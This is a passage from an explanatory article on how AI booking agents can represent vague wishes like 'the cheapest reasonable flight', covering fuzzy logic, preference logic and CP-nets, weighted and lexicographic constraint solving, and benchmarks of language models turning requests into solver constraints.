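His proof relies on one equivalence. In ordinary logic, "it is not the case that P is true and Q is false" means the same as "either Q is true, or P and Q are both false". Let P be "flight A is reasonable", with degree 0, and let Q be "a journey of seven and a half hours is reasonable", with degree 0.5. Zadeh's rules give the first sentence degree 1 and the second degree 0.5.

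Dubois, Prade and Smets answer that no serious fuzzy logician accepts this equivalence, because it depends on the law that every statement is either true or false. Fuzzy logic keeps a smaller set of equivalences and doesn't collapse into two-valued logic. They are right that the theorem doesn't refute fuzzy logic. But engineers and solvers constantly simplify formulas with the rules of ordinary logic, and a rewrite that changes nothing in a yes-or-no specification could halve a plan's grade in a fuzzy one. Chandrasekaran similarly accepts the reply as formally reasonable but expects such a system to be hard to work with.

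The "paradoxical success" in Elkan's title refers to machines such as camcorders that steady the picture and the Honda Accord's automatic transmission, which used fuzzy logic by 1994. Yet Elkan searched databases covering more than 1.3 million papers and found no report of an *expert system*, a program that reasons from specialist knowledge, in everyday use with fuzzy logic as its main way of handling uncertainty. He concluded that the machines' controllers worked for reasons other than fuzzy logic. They had fewer than 100 rules, they didn't feed one rule's conclusion into another, and people or learning programs had tuned their numerical settings until the machine performed well.

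Berenji replies that the controllers need so few rules because each fuzzy condition covers a wide range of situations, and he describes newer controllers that reason in several stages. Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, rejects Elkan's division between controllers and expert systems, but argues that fuzzy logicians still need to give a positive account of why their logic is right for vagueness. Booking a flight takes shallow reasoning, as a controller does, since the agent only combines a few grades. But it lacks the tuning, because a traveller may take a particular trip only once, while a camcorder's designers can adjust its curves over thousands of test shots.

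### Where the curves come from

The phrase "the cheapest reasonable flight" doesn't determine the curves, and small changes to them can change the booking. In the example, cheapness reached 0 at £310. The next table shows how high that end point has to be before the agent prefers C to B, with everything else unchanged.

| Version of "and" | C beats B if cheapness reaches 0 above |
|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | £260 |
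| Product | £310 |
| Minimum | £510 |

The result depends on the shape of the curves as well as their end points. If the reasonableness curve were lower in the middle, so that six hours got 0.64 instead of 0.8, even the minimum would no longer favour B. The starting point of the cheapness curve also matters. Suppose the £60 was the price of flight A, the cheapest on the list, which nobody would have booked anyway, and A then sold out. Restarting the curve at £110 would raise B's cheapness to 1 and C's to 0.8, and the two flights would tie under all three rules.

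The same criticism applies to the temporal logics. *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (2015) and *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) both object that LTL[F] leaves designers to supply the numbers or functions, and the later paper adds that LTL[F] gives no justification for using the minimum for "and". Both propose logics whose degrees come from the pattern of events over time. For example, a rule that holds from some point onwards gets a higher degree than one that keeps failing. This removes one source of arbitrary numbers, but it doesn't help to grade a six-hour flight.

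Taking the minimum requires less information from the curves than the alternatives do, because the resulting ranking depends only on which grades are higher than which. Stretching or squeezing the grades on both curves in the same way leaves the ranking unchanged. But this method still compares grades across the two curves, and a user who can easily rank six hours against eight may find it odd to be asked whether six hours is more "reasonable" than £150 is "cheap".

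Smith answers that many curves fit the way people use a word, and no single curve is the correct one. An agent could adopt this view by testing whether one flight comes out best on every acceptable curve, just as it tested every cutoff between 5 and 10 hours. With the product and straight-line curves, B beats C for every end point from £250 to £300, so the agent wouldn't need to choose an end point. If the range extended to £400, no flight would come out best at every end point, and the agent would have to ask which flight the user prefers.

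## Describing wishes as comparisons between outcomes

A user who can't say how reasonable a six-hour journey is may still know which of two flights they would rather take. *Preference logic*, the study of reasoning about what is better than what, starts from such comparisons. On this approach, much of a request describes a ranking of outcomes, so a plan should be judged by whether a better one is available rather than by whether it "meets" the request.

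### Other things being equal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preference Logic* (2025) traces the subject to a 1957 book by Sören Halldén and to Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963). Von Wright explained preferences in terms of changes. For example, a traveller who prefers an aisle seat to a hot meal would rather lose the meal than the seat if their ticket includes both, and would rather gain the seat than the meal if it includes neither.

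His logic rests on five principles:

1. Someone who prefers P to Q does not prefer Q to P.
2. Someone who prefers P to Q, and Q to R, prefers P to R.
3. Preferring P to Q means preferring P without Q to Q without P.
4. Preferring a flight to "a bus or a train" means preferring it to a bus and also preferring it to a train.
5. Someone who prefers P to Q does so when an unrelated fact is true of both, and also when it is false of both.

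The fifth principle makes these preferences hold *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal". Sven Ove Hansson opens *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) with a remark he made to his wife, that "a round table is better than a square one". He meant that he would choose the round one from two tables of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table would do.

The logicians van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, turn this idea into a definition. They start with a set of outcomes, some of which are better than others, and a list Γ of facts to hold fixed. "Q is better than P, other things being equal" is true if

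- outcome *v* is better than outcome *u* whenever P holds in *u*, Q holds in *v*, and *u* and *v* agree on everything in Γ.

Modal logic can express comparisons between outcomes, using operators for what holds in other possible situations. One operator means "in some outcome at least as good as this one". Another, written [Γ], means "in every outcome that agrees with this one on Γ", as Liu (2013) explains in *New Logical Perspectives on Ceteris Paribus Preference*.

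Someone has to choose which facts go in Γ. If it contained every fact, the preference would never apply, because any two flights differ at least in their flight numbers. Hansson avoids this by describing outcomes only in as much detail as the context requires. "Cheaper is better" can also mean that cheaper flights are *normally* better, with exceptions such as an airline about to go bankrupt. Van Benthem and colleagues keep that reading separate because a full account of it also needs a theory of what is normal.

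### From ranked flights to general statements

A ranking of individual flights doesn't settle which general statements about the user's preferences are true. For example, if a user would rank the four flights C, B, D, A, from best to worst, that ranking alone doesn't establish whether the user generally prefers a three-hour flight to a longer one.

| Reading | True for this user? |
|---|---|
| Every three-hour flight is better than every longer one | No, B is better than D |
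| For every longer flight, there is a better three-hour one | Yes, C is better than A and B |
| Some three-hour flight is better than some longer one | Yes, C is better than B |
| Every three-hour flight is better than every longer one at the same price | Nothing on the list contradicts it, since no two prices match |

Logicians call this the *lifting problem*. Van Benthem and colleagues define eight readings by switching between "every" and "some", and between "better" and "at least as good". They take von Wright to mean the first reading, restricted to cases where other things are equal, as in the last row. Without this restriction, an agent would rank D above B and spend an extra £180 of the user's money. The third reading is too weak to be useful, because its opposite, "some longer flight is better than some three-hour one", is also true of this user, which breaks von Wright's first principle.

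### Networks of conditional preferences

Preferences often depend on each other, as in "direct rather than one stop; if one stop, a day flight rather than a night flight". In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) designed *conditional preference networks* for such statements. A network has a node for each feature and an arrow from one feature to another if the first affects preferences about the second. Each node has a table that ranks its feature's values, other things being equal, for every combination of values of the features with arrows to it.

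The sample request doesn't cover whether a direct flight should be by day or at night. Suppose the traveller adds that on a direct flight they would rather travel at night and sleep, and that they like an aisle seat at night and a window seat by day.

| Feature | Depends on | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | nothing | direct over one stop |
| Day or night | stops | if direct, night over day; if one stop, day over night |
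| Seat | day or night | if night, aisle over window; if day, window over aisle |

This network is *acyclic*, meaning that no feature depends on itself through a loop of arrows. In an acyclic network, a program can find the best combination by starting with the features that depend on no others and giving each feature in turn its best value. Here the program chooses direct, then night, then aisle. If no direct flights are left, it chooses one stop, then day, then window. Forty yes-or-no features have over a trillion combinations, but this procedure takes only 40 steps.

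But it may return a combination that no airline sells. Fixing one value handles "no direct flights" but not "no aisle seats on direct night flights", so the agent then has to compare the flights that do exist.

### Comparing two given flights

To prove that one combination is better than another, a program looks for a chain of *improving flips*. Each flip changes one feature to a value that its table ranks higher. For example, these flips prove that a direct day flight with a window seat is better than a one-stop night flight with a window seat:

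1. one stop, night, window → one stop, day, window
2. one stop, day, window → direct, day, window

Anyone can check each flip against a single row of a table. The order of the flips matters because if the program changed "one stop" to "direct" first, it would reach a direct night flight, and changing night to day would then make the outcome worse.

The tables rank all but one of the 28 possible pairs. No chain connects a direct day flight with an aisle seat to a one-stop day flight with a window seat, in either direction. The first has the wrong time of day and the wrong seat, while the second has only the wrong number of stops. The tables rank the other pairs partly through a priority that the traveller never stated. Getting a feature wrong is worse than getting wrong another feature that depends on it, so a direct flight at the wrong time of day ranks above a one-stop flight at the right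 time, if both have the right seat.

Finding a chain can be very hard. A feature may have to flip back and forth many times to let others change, so even the shortest chain can be exponentially long. The difficulty depends on the shape of the network. For yes-or-no features:

| Network | Difficulty of comparing two combinations |
|---|---|
| Tree, where each feature depends on at most one other | time proportional to the square of the number of features |
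| No loops, even if the arrows' directions are ignored, and few arrows into each feature | polynomial time |
| At most one directed path between any two features | NP-complete |
| Any shape, including loops | PSPACE-complete |

Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues proved the last result in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014) by turning planning problems into comparisons. A planner searches for actions that lead from a starting state to a goal, just as the program searches for flips that lead from one combination to another, and planning of this kind is PSPACE-complete. The search can be very slow, but it doesn't need much memory, because a program that guessed each flip would only have to store the current combination. According to *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018), the exact difficulty for acyclic networks in general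 was still an open problem.

Sorting a list of flights is easier. If the network is acyclic, a program can quickly find an order that never contradicts the tables, without working out which pairs of flights the tables rank. That order is enough for showing the user a list, but it doesn't prove that a flight is worse than the ones above it.

### The four flights again

The flight example needs only two preferences, "cheaper is better" and "shorter is better", other things being equal. C is as fast as D and cheaper, so a single flip proves that C is better. In each of the other five pairs, the cheaper flight takes longer. The two preferences therefore rule out D but leave A, B and C unranked.

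The proof that D is not the best choice needs no cutoff, probability or curve. It holds for any user who agrees with the two statements, whatever they think "reasonable" means. It assumes, however, that nothing else matters to them. If C left at five in the morning and D at noon, other things would not be equal, and the agent could no longer rule out D.

The method is most useful on long lists with few features. If 100 flights had unrelated prices and journey times, about 5 on average would remain after this kind of comparison. A third unrelated feature would raise that to about 14. The comparison rules out fewer real flights, because faster flights tend to cost more and so fewer are both slower and more expensive than another flight.

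The two statements don't settle whether saving three hours is worth £40, so they don't determine whether B or C is better. They don't even rule out flight A, which is the cheapest but takes fifteen hours. Boutilier and colleagues point out that preferences of this kind don't imply any trade-offs, and that one way to get a complete ranking is to give each feature a weight, which makes the method numerical again.

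### Gaps that an agent may fill silently

Treating unranked flights as equally good leads to a contradiction. C and A are unranked, and so are A and D. If "unranked" meant "equally good", C would be as good as A and A as good as D, so C would be as good as D, which it isn't. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) therefore gives people four answers to choose from when they compare two options: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the data used to align AI systems for generally leaving out the fourth answer.

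Language models tend to leave it out too. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one task, they gave a model a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. The ranking often doesn't determine the answer. For example, it doesn't show whether someone would rather have their first and fourth choices or their second and third.

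On almost every undetermined pair, all four models picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that bundle held one item and the other held twenty. This is a *lexicographic order*, in which a less important wish counts only when the more important ones are tied. This assumption rarely appeared in the models' responses. When they could write and run code, their programs used the same assumption, and their answers to these undetermined questions were always wrong. An explicit "not enough information" option helped in some tasks, but in another it led Claude to choose it even when the answer was determined.

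An agent with this habit could decide that price comes first and book flight A. Checking that its program sorted the flights correctly would not reveal the problem.

### Inconsistent and improvised preferences

People can also state preferences that no ranking fits. Suppose flight A is the cheapest, flight B costs £50 more and takes nine hours less, and flight C costs £40 more than B and takes three hours less than B. A user might prefer B to A and C to B, but prefer A to C because they refuse to pay £90 more than the cheapest fare. Each flight is then worse to the user than one of the others. A program can detect this cycle, but the logic gives no reason to drop any particular preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logic mostly describes the preferences of rational people.

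Acyclic CP-nets avoid the problem as long as their tables contain only strict preferences, because some ranking always fits them. Allowing "I don't mind" can bring the problem back. Take a traveller who doesn't mind whether they leave from Heathrow or Gatwick, as long as they return to the same airport, where their car is. A careless translation goes wrong as follows:

1. Leaving from Heathrow, the traveller would rather return to Heathrow than to Gatwick.
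2. With the return fixed at Gatwick, they supposedly don't mind where they leave from, so leaving from Heathrow is as good as leaving from Gatwick.
3. Leaving from Gatwick, they would rather return to Gatwick than to Heathrow.
4. With the return fixed at Heathrow, they again supposedly don't mind where they leave from.

Taken together, these four steps rank the Heathrow round trip above itself. The traveller's wish is sensible, but it is a mistake to read "I don't mind" as "other things being equal". Boutilier and colleagues suggest merging such features into one, so that the agent ranks whole pairs of airports.

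Improvised answers are harder to detect. As with cutoffs, a user may not decide until the agent asks, and the wording may affect the decision. The Stanford entry describes a model by Franz Dietrich and Christian List in which a person's ranking depends on which properties are salient to them at the time. Asking about a meeting at noon would make journey time salient, while asking about the month's budget would make price salient. The agent can still use the answer for the current booking, since the user is choosing between two real flights. But storing it as a rule for future trips assumes that the preference is stable, which it may not be.

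### A good-enough level first

A ranking also sets no minimum standard. If the search returned only flight A, an agent that booked the top-ranked flight would buy a fifteen-hour journey. The word "reasonable" seems to be there to prevent this.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that there was no evidence that people facing complex choices rank all the outcomes and calculate the best. He proposed that they often divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and look for an option that is sure to be satisfactory. He later called this *satisficing*. In his example, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory.

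Simon defended treating both $16,000 and $25,000 as satisfactory, even though $25,000 is better, because offers may arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. An agent watching for concert tickets or changing fares faces a similar choice. Satisficing also saves effort. Simon estimated that looking only for clearly winning positions could cut the number of lines of play to examine in a chess position from about 10²⁴ to fewer than 100.

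"The cheapest reasonable flight" combines the two ideas. An agent can check flights from the cheapest up and stop at the first one with a satisfactory journey time. With a level of 7 hours, it rejects A and books B without looking at C or D. But that level is a cutoff, so setting it raises all the difficulties of choosing a cutoff again.

Adding "book nothing" to the list of outcomes gives an agent a sensible rule for when to stop, but this comparison doesn't capture the floor set by "reasonable". Someone who would otherwise miss a wedding might take a fifteen-hour flight over no flight and still call it unreasonable. Simon mentions a similar comparison from economics, which puts the seller's limit at the price where selling and not selling are equally attractive.

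## Solving problems with hard and soft constraints

A solver can combine hard constraints, which set a minimum standard, with soft constraints, which rank the plans that meet it. It then searches for the best plan, often among far more combinations than anyone could list.

Most plans break some wish, so the solver needs a rule for comparing broken wishes. With *weighted penalties*, it gives each broken wish a penalty and adds them up, so a low price can make up for a long journey. With a *lexicographic order*, it ranks the wishes, and doing better on a lower-ranked wish can't make up for doing worse on a higher-ranked one.

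### Maximum satisfiability

Many solvers work on formulas built from statements that are either true or false. A formula is a list of *clauses*, each made of alternatives joined by "or", and a plan satisfies a clause if at least one alternative is true. In *weighted partial MaxSAT* (maximum satisfiability), some clauses are hard and the rest are soft, and each soft clause has a weight. The solver must satisfy every hard clause and minimize the total weight of the broken soft clauses.

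Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*, give an example with two hard clauses and two soft ones. Their variables are abstract, but the same clauses could describe a trip:

| Clause | Possible meaning | Type |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ or *x*₂ | The traveller flies or takes the train | hard |
| not *x*₂, or *x*₃ | A traveller who takes the train stays overnight | hard |
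| not *x*₁ | The traveller doesn't fly | soft, weight 1 |
| not *x*₃ | The traveller doesn't stay overnight | soft, weight 3 |

Flying there and back in a day breaks one wish, for a penalty of 1. Taking the train forces an overnight stay, for a penalty of 3. No plan has a penalty of 0, because a traveller who doesn't fly has to take the train and stay overnight. Flying is therefore the best plan. On larger problems, a solver also proves that a plan is best by showing that the hard clauses rule out every plan with a lower penalty.

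Planning languages have soft constraints too. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a standard way to describe planning problems, and PDDL3 introduced soft goals. The user names a goal and marks it as a preference, and the formula that scores plans can then penalize those that break it. A preference can also apply to the whole course of a plan, such as never phoning anyone. Orvalho and colleagues point out that earlier work on preferences and MaxSAT typically required users to write in PDDL, which takes training.

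### One definition for many kinds of constraint

By the early 1990s, researchers had developed fuzzy, weighted and probabilistic constraints separately, each with its own theory and algorithms. Bistarelli, Montanari and Rossi (1997), in *Semiring-based constraint satisfaction and optimization*, brought them under one definition. Their structure, a type of *semiring*, has three parts:

- a set of levels of satisfaction, with a best and a worst level,
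- an operation ⊗ that combines the levels of all the constraints into one level for the plan, and
- an operation ⊕ that compares two levels and returns the better one.

Changing the three parts produces the different kinds of constraint.

| Constraints | Levels | ⊗ | ⊕ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | false, true | and | or |
| Fuzzy | 0 to 1 | take the smaller | take the larger |
| Probabilistic | 0 to 1 | multiply | take the larger |
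| Weighted | costs from 0 to ∞ | add | take the smaller |

In the weighted version, a cost of ∞ represents a broken hard constraint, since no saving elsewhere can make up for it.

The levels don't have to form a single ranking. A flight's level could be the pair of its price and journey time, with one pair better than another only if it is at least as good on both. As with the earlier comparisons, this rules out flight D but leaves A, B and C unranked.

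With a shared definition, a theorem proved once applies to every kind of constraint that meets its conditions. One such theorem concerns *constraint propagation*, in which a solver saves time by using one constraint to rule out values in another. Bistarelli, Fargier and colleagues explain in *Semiring-Based and Valued CSPs Revisited* that the usual method works for any kind of constraint where combining a level with itself changes nothing. This holds when levels are combined with "and" or by taking the smaller number, but not when they are added. With addition, a method that processes the same constraint twice may count its penalty twice, and can run forever or change the problem. Later algorithms avoid this by subtracting a penalty from one constraint whenever they move it to another.

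The framework suits preferences expressed as numbers. Bistarelli and Rossi acknowledge in *Semiring-based soft constraints* that it handles comparisons and conditional preferences, such as those in CP-nets, less well. In its original form, it also can't reward a plan, because adding a constraint can lower the plan's preference level but never raise it.

### A price for each extra hour

In the flight example, suppose the first 5 hours of a journey are free and each further hour counts as £*w*. The solver then minimises

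- cost(*p*) = price(*p*) + *w* × max(0, time(*p*) − 5).

| Flight | Cost | *w* = £5 | *w* = £20 | *w* = £50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (£60, 15 hours) | 60 + 10*w* | **£110** | £260 | £560 |
| B (£110, 6 hours) | 110 + *w* | £115 | **£130** | £160 |
| C (£150, 3 hours) | 150 | £150 | £150 | **£150** |
| D (£290, 3 hours) | 290 | £290 | £290 | £290 |

Flight A is best if *w* is below about £5.56, B if it is between £5.56 and £40, and C if it is above £40. At £20 an hour, under the formula, a six-hour journey is worth taking to save £40 but not to save £5, a trade-off that a time limit alone couldn't express.

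If *w* is a fifth of *L*, the formula gives the same costs for journeys of 5 to 10 hours as the earlier calculation, which used an unknown cutoff and a cost of £*L* for an unreasonable journey. Beyond 10 hours, the formula's penalty keeps growing while the earlier one stays at £*L*, so flight A is penalised more. A still wins for a user who puts a very low price on time. Adding a hard limit of 10 hours rules out A, and B then wins at every *w* below £40.

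If a lexicographic order puts time first, C and D tie at three hours, and C wins because it is cheaper. If price comes first, A wins, and time makes no difference because no two prices are equal. Neither order selects B, which is second best on both time and price. Strict priority can also give absurd results. If time came first and the list included a flight one minute shorter than C for £2,000, the agent would book it.

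Making the first wish a yes-or-no condition avoids that. If the order of priority is "at most 7 hours, then price", flights B, C and D all meet the condition, and B is the cheapest. A hard limit of 7 hours gives the same result unless only flight A is left. In that case the agent books A, whereas with a hard limit it would report that no flight qualifies.

A solver can prove that its answer is optimal under any of these rules, but the proof holds only for the chosen weights or priorities, just as a result based on a cutoff holds only for that cutoff.

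### Language models that write the constraints

Few travellers could write clauses or choose semirings, so researchers have asked language models to do it for them. Orvalho and colleagues tested four models on 300 problems from three families:

- choosing the largest set of points in a network with no two of them connected,
- scheduling jobs, and
- choosing sets that together cover every required item.

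Each problem came in four versions, one without preferences and three with different preferences. The models either answered directly or wrote Python code, with or without a MaxSAT solver. An answer counted as correct if it obeyed every hard constraint and had the same penalty as the best solution to a reference version. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Family | Direct answer | Code without a solver | MaxSAT code, after writing a plan |
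|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected points | 0% | 11% | 56% |
| Scheduling | 0% | 14% | 59% |
| Covering sets | 34% | 46% | 87% |

GPT-5.5's scores were all within five percentage points of these. Both models date from early 2026, so newer models may score higher unaided.

With a solver, the models no longer made mistakes in searching for a plan, but they still made mistakes in setting up the problem. GPT-5.5 with a solver got 92% of the scheduling problems right both with no preferences and with one kind of preference, but 20% with each of the other two kinds. Writing a plan first helped the two strongest models and sometimes hurt the others. On scheduling, it lowered Qwen3-Coder's score from 22% to 4%.

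One of their scheduling problems has six jobs, eight time slots and a preferred deadline for each job. The request is for the "lexicographically earliest" among schedules with the same penalty. The last column below shows an alternative worked out for comparison.

| Job | Must come after | Preferred latest slot | GPT-5.5's direct answer | GPT-5.5's MaxSAT code | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
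| J0 | J5 | 4 (high priority) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| J1 | J2 and J3 | 0 (high priority) | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| J2 | – | 5 (high priority) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| J3 | – | 2 (medium) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| J4 | J5 | 3 (medium) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| J5 | – | 3 (medium) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The direct answer breaks a hard constraint by running J1 before J2. The MaxSAT schedule satisfies every hard constraint and misses only J1's deadline, which no schedule can meet because two other jobs have to come first. Orvalho and colleagues present it as optimal, and it has the lowest possible penalty. But the alternative is better on the tie-break, because it misses the same single deadline and starts J0 three slots earlier. Either schedule would pass their test, which compares only hard constraints and penalties.

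### From "must" and "hope" to tiers

The deadlines in that problem came with priorities, but in ordinary requests a model often has to infer from the wording how much each wish matters. *ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SoftOR to test whether models can do this. It also presents a method, ASTOR, in which a language model writes the problem in a small formal language designed for hard and soft constraints. Ordinary software then checks the result, translates it into code and runs a solver.

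ASTOR solved 88.5% of SoftOR's 355 problems. The best competing method, a group of language-model agents called Chain-of-Experts, solved 84.8%, or 13 fewer problems. The model solved 83.7% when asked to write solver code without the formal language, and 52.7% when asked for the answer directly.

| Part of SoftOR | Problems | What signals priority | ASTOR | Best rival | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
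| COMPASS | 85 | a statement that all wishes are equal | 98.8% | 98.8% | 56.5% |
| TravelPlanner | 180 | words such as "must" and "hope" | 85.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| LexiBench | 75 | the same words, plus comparisons | 92.0% | 89.3% | 5.3% |
| Nurse Rostering | 15 | phrases such as "slightly prefers" | 8 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Most of the gain comes from using a solver. When Goel and colleagues gave the formal language to a model that had to answer directly, without a solver, its accuracy didn't change. ASTOR's advantage over plain solver code depends on the model. On a sample of 45 problems, ASTOR solved the most with GPT-5 and tied for the most with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, it solved 27%, while plain solver code solved 44%.

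For the travel problems, Goel and colleagues used a distinction from linguistics to sort wishes into what must hold, what the speaker plans to achieve and what the speaker wants.

| Tier | Typical words |
|---|---|
| Hard constraint | must, need, cannot, essential |
| Strong preference | should, plan to, intend to, important |
| Weak preference | would like, prefer, hope, ideally |

The tiers are lexicographic, so one preference stated as a plan outweighs any number stated as hopes, and cost only breaks ties. This is a questionable reading of how people talk. If a traveller says, "I'm planning to eat Italian one night, and I'd really like a room to myself," the rule puts the Italian meal ahead of the room, though many people would care more about the room. It also treats "plan to" as a preference but "do not plan" as a hard constraint.

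Goel and colleagues assigned all the priorities themselves. The 88.5% therefore measures how often ASTOR's solution scored as well as the best one under their reading of the words, not how often a traveller would have been happy with the plan. For the travel problems, they also told every method that a less important wish can never make up for a more important one. The models therefore had to sort the wishes into tiers, but not work out whether the traveller would accept a trade-off between wishes.

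### Hidden weights for "slightly prefers"

The nurse problems use weighted penalties. The original data gave each nurse's request for a shift a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and Goel and colleagues replaced these with "slightly prefers", "prefers" and "strongly prefers". They described having too few nurses (weight 100) as "far more serious" than having too many (weight 1). The models received only the phrases and had to assign their own weights. The benchmark then scored each roster with the original weights.

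Goel and colleagues acknowledge that 3, 14, 86 and 1592 would put the phrases in the same order. A model could therefore rank the phrases correctly and still produce a roster that counts as wrong. ASTOR's seven misses were only 1 to 4 penalty points above the best possible score. When the researchers reran the test with the original weights supplied, ASTOR solved 12 of the 15 problems instead of 8, and plain solver code solved 14 instead of 9. The remaining attempts produced no valid roster. Every valid roster was optimal, so guessing the weights had probably caused the earlier near misses.

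They also show with a small example how much the choice of formulation matters. Alice works eight-hour shifts, has Wednesday off and needs at least 16 hours in the week. Monday and Tuesday are shifts she "strongly prefers", Thursday is one she only "slightly prefers", and her manager wants to keep her hours down. Suppose the schedule with the fewest points is chosen, with 3 points for each strongly preferred shift she misses, 1 for a slightly preferred shift she misses, and 1 for each hour she works. Alice then works only Monday and Tuesday, because adding Thursday would add eight points for hours and remove one penalty point. In a lexicographic order that puts her preferences ahead of the hours, she works all three days.

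### Wishes traded for money

ASTOR sometimes used weights when the request called for strict priority. It got six of the 75 LexiBench problems wrong. In five of them, it added the cost to the penalties for broken wishes, so the solver could choose a cheaper option that met fewer wishes. In one of these, a buyer lists five equally important wishes for a laptop and wants price to decide only if there is a tie. ASTOR chose a laptop that met three wishes, although another met four. In the sixth problem, it gave top priority to the wishes that the request explicitly says to sacrifice first.

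Plain solver code made a different mistake in five of its eight wrong answers on LexiBench. It satisfied the right wishes but didn't pick the cheapest of the tied options.

On the travel problems, ASTOR turned 17 of 124 preferences into hard constraints, though this did no harm in 11 cases. Goel and colleagues also count it as a mistake that ASTOR treated a wish described as "the one thing we will not trade" as a hard constraint, though a user who wrote that might well have meant it as one.

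A solution can match the benchmark's answer and still be strange. In one problem, a team divides 29 days of work among erosion control, wetland repair, planting and trails, with at least one day for each. The top preference is to give erosion control and wetland repair at least 21 days combined. The lesser preferences are to use all 29 days, to give planting at least 10 and to give trails at least 10. The solver gave wetland repair 26 days and the other three tasks one day each.

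That allocation is optimal because meeting the top wish leaves at most 8 days for planting and trails, so neither can reach 10. A lexicographic objective in ASTOR only counts broken wishes, so 1 day of planting is no worse than 7. Giving the four tasks 11, 10, 4 and 4 days would satisfy the same wishes and seems much closer to what the team wanted. A weighted penalty for each missing day would at least push the solver to use the spare days on planting and trails.

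### Adjusting the problem in conversation

If a user can see the plan, they can correct some of these mistakes themselves. Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *LAPPI*, built a system for planning a day of sightseeing in which the user and a language model set up the problem together:

1. The user describes what they like, and GPT-4 suggests places to visit.
2. The user picks some of the places and enters a time limit.
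3. GPT-4 gives each place a preference score from 0 to 10 and estimates how long to spend there, while Google Maps supplies the travel times.
4. A solver finds the route with the best balance of preference scores and time within the limit.
5. The user looks at the route, changes the places or the description, and runs the solver again.

Twelve people used two versions of LAPPI and their usual tools (Google Maps, web search and ChatGPT) to plan days in cities they had never visited. All 24 LAPPI plans kept to the time limit, but 4 of the 12 plans made with the usual tools ran over. Participants found LAPPI easier and more efficient, and had more confidence in its plans.

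The 12 participants did not rate the final plans as significantly better at reflecting their preferences, though a study this small could easily have missed a modest difference. But the improvements it did find, such as sensible routes that fit the time available, are mostly ones that a solver would produce even if GPT-4 chose the scores badly.

LAPPI's users can change the places, scores and durations, but not the form of the problem. A user can't require an early lunch, for example, because the system has no constraint on when to visit a restaurant. Kuroki and colleagues note that users can't tell which requests the solver can handle, so a refusal may confuse them. The system also doesn't explain why it left a place out, which one participant wanted to know. Without that explanation, a user can't easily tell whether GPT-4 misjudged their taste or the place was too far away.

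### False precision

One objection to weights is that they are more exact than the user's wishes. A user who asks for a reasonable flight hasn't said that an hour is worth £20, and may never have thought about it. The solver still uses the £20 figure as if it were exact and returns a single best flight.

An agent can answer this by reporting the range of weights that lead to the same choice. For the four flights, it could say, "B is the best choice if saving an hour is worth between about £6 and £40 to you." Most people can tell whether they fall within that range without choosing a number. In the example of the train and the overnight stay, the weights of 1 and 3 matter even less, because flying is the best plan whenever the traveller minds flying less than staying overnight. For Alice, any weight below 8 for "slightly prefers" gives the same roster, as long as "strongly prefers" has a higher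 weight.

With only one weight, two runs of the solver are enough to check a whole range. Each flight's cost rises in a straight line as *w* increases, so a flight that costs at least as much as B at £10 and at £30 can't cost less than B anywhere in between. This doesn't work for cutoffs, because a flight can be the best choice in the middle of a range but not at either end. With several weights, the solver has to test every combination of their highest and lowest values, which means 8 runs for three weights and 1,024 for ten.

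The range also depends on the rest of the formula. If the penalty started after 4 hours instead of 5, B would win only up to £20 an hour instead of £40. If it started after 5 hours 30 minutes, B would win up to £80. An agent that reports only the range for *w* doesn't show the user that the range depends on when the penalty starts. If the user's likely values fall on both sides of a boundary, the agent still has to ask which flight they prefer.

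## Leaving vague words to someone's judgement

A user who can't say how much an hour of travel time is worth to them may still look at a six-hour flight for £110 and say at once that it is acceptable. Some philosophers and lawyers conclude that words like "reasonable" work by leaving a decision to whoever will know the circumstances. If so, replacing the word with a number in advance removes the discretion that made it useful.

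### Cases nobody foresaw

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that even a word that seems exact can have cases where nothing settles whether it applies. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes his example of someone who sees a cat in the next room. If the animal later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, neither past use of the word "cat" nor any further fact would determine whether it was one. Waismann called this *open texture*.

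He distinguished open texture from vagueness, which people can reduce by giving more accurate rules. A user can sharpen "reasonable" to "at most 7 hours" because they know roughly where the doubtful cases lie, but nobody can write a rule for a case they haven't imagined. The sharpened version has open texture too. If an airline starts selling a ticket with a free hotel night halfway, the 7-hour limit doesn't settle whether the night counts as part of the journey.

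People usually deal with such cases when they arise. The word "mother" caused little trouble until one woman could provide the egg and another carry the child. People then coined terms such as "gestational mother". *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. This matters less to an agent, which has the same practical problem whether its instructions don't provide an answer or it can't find the one they provide.

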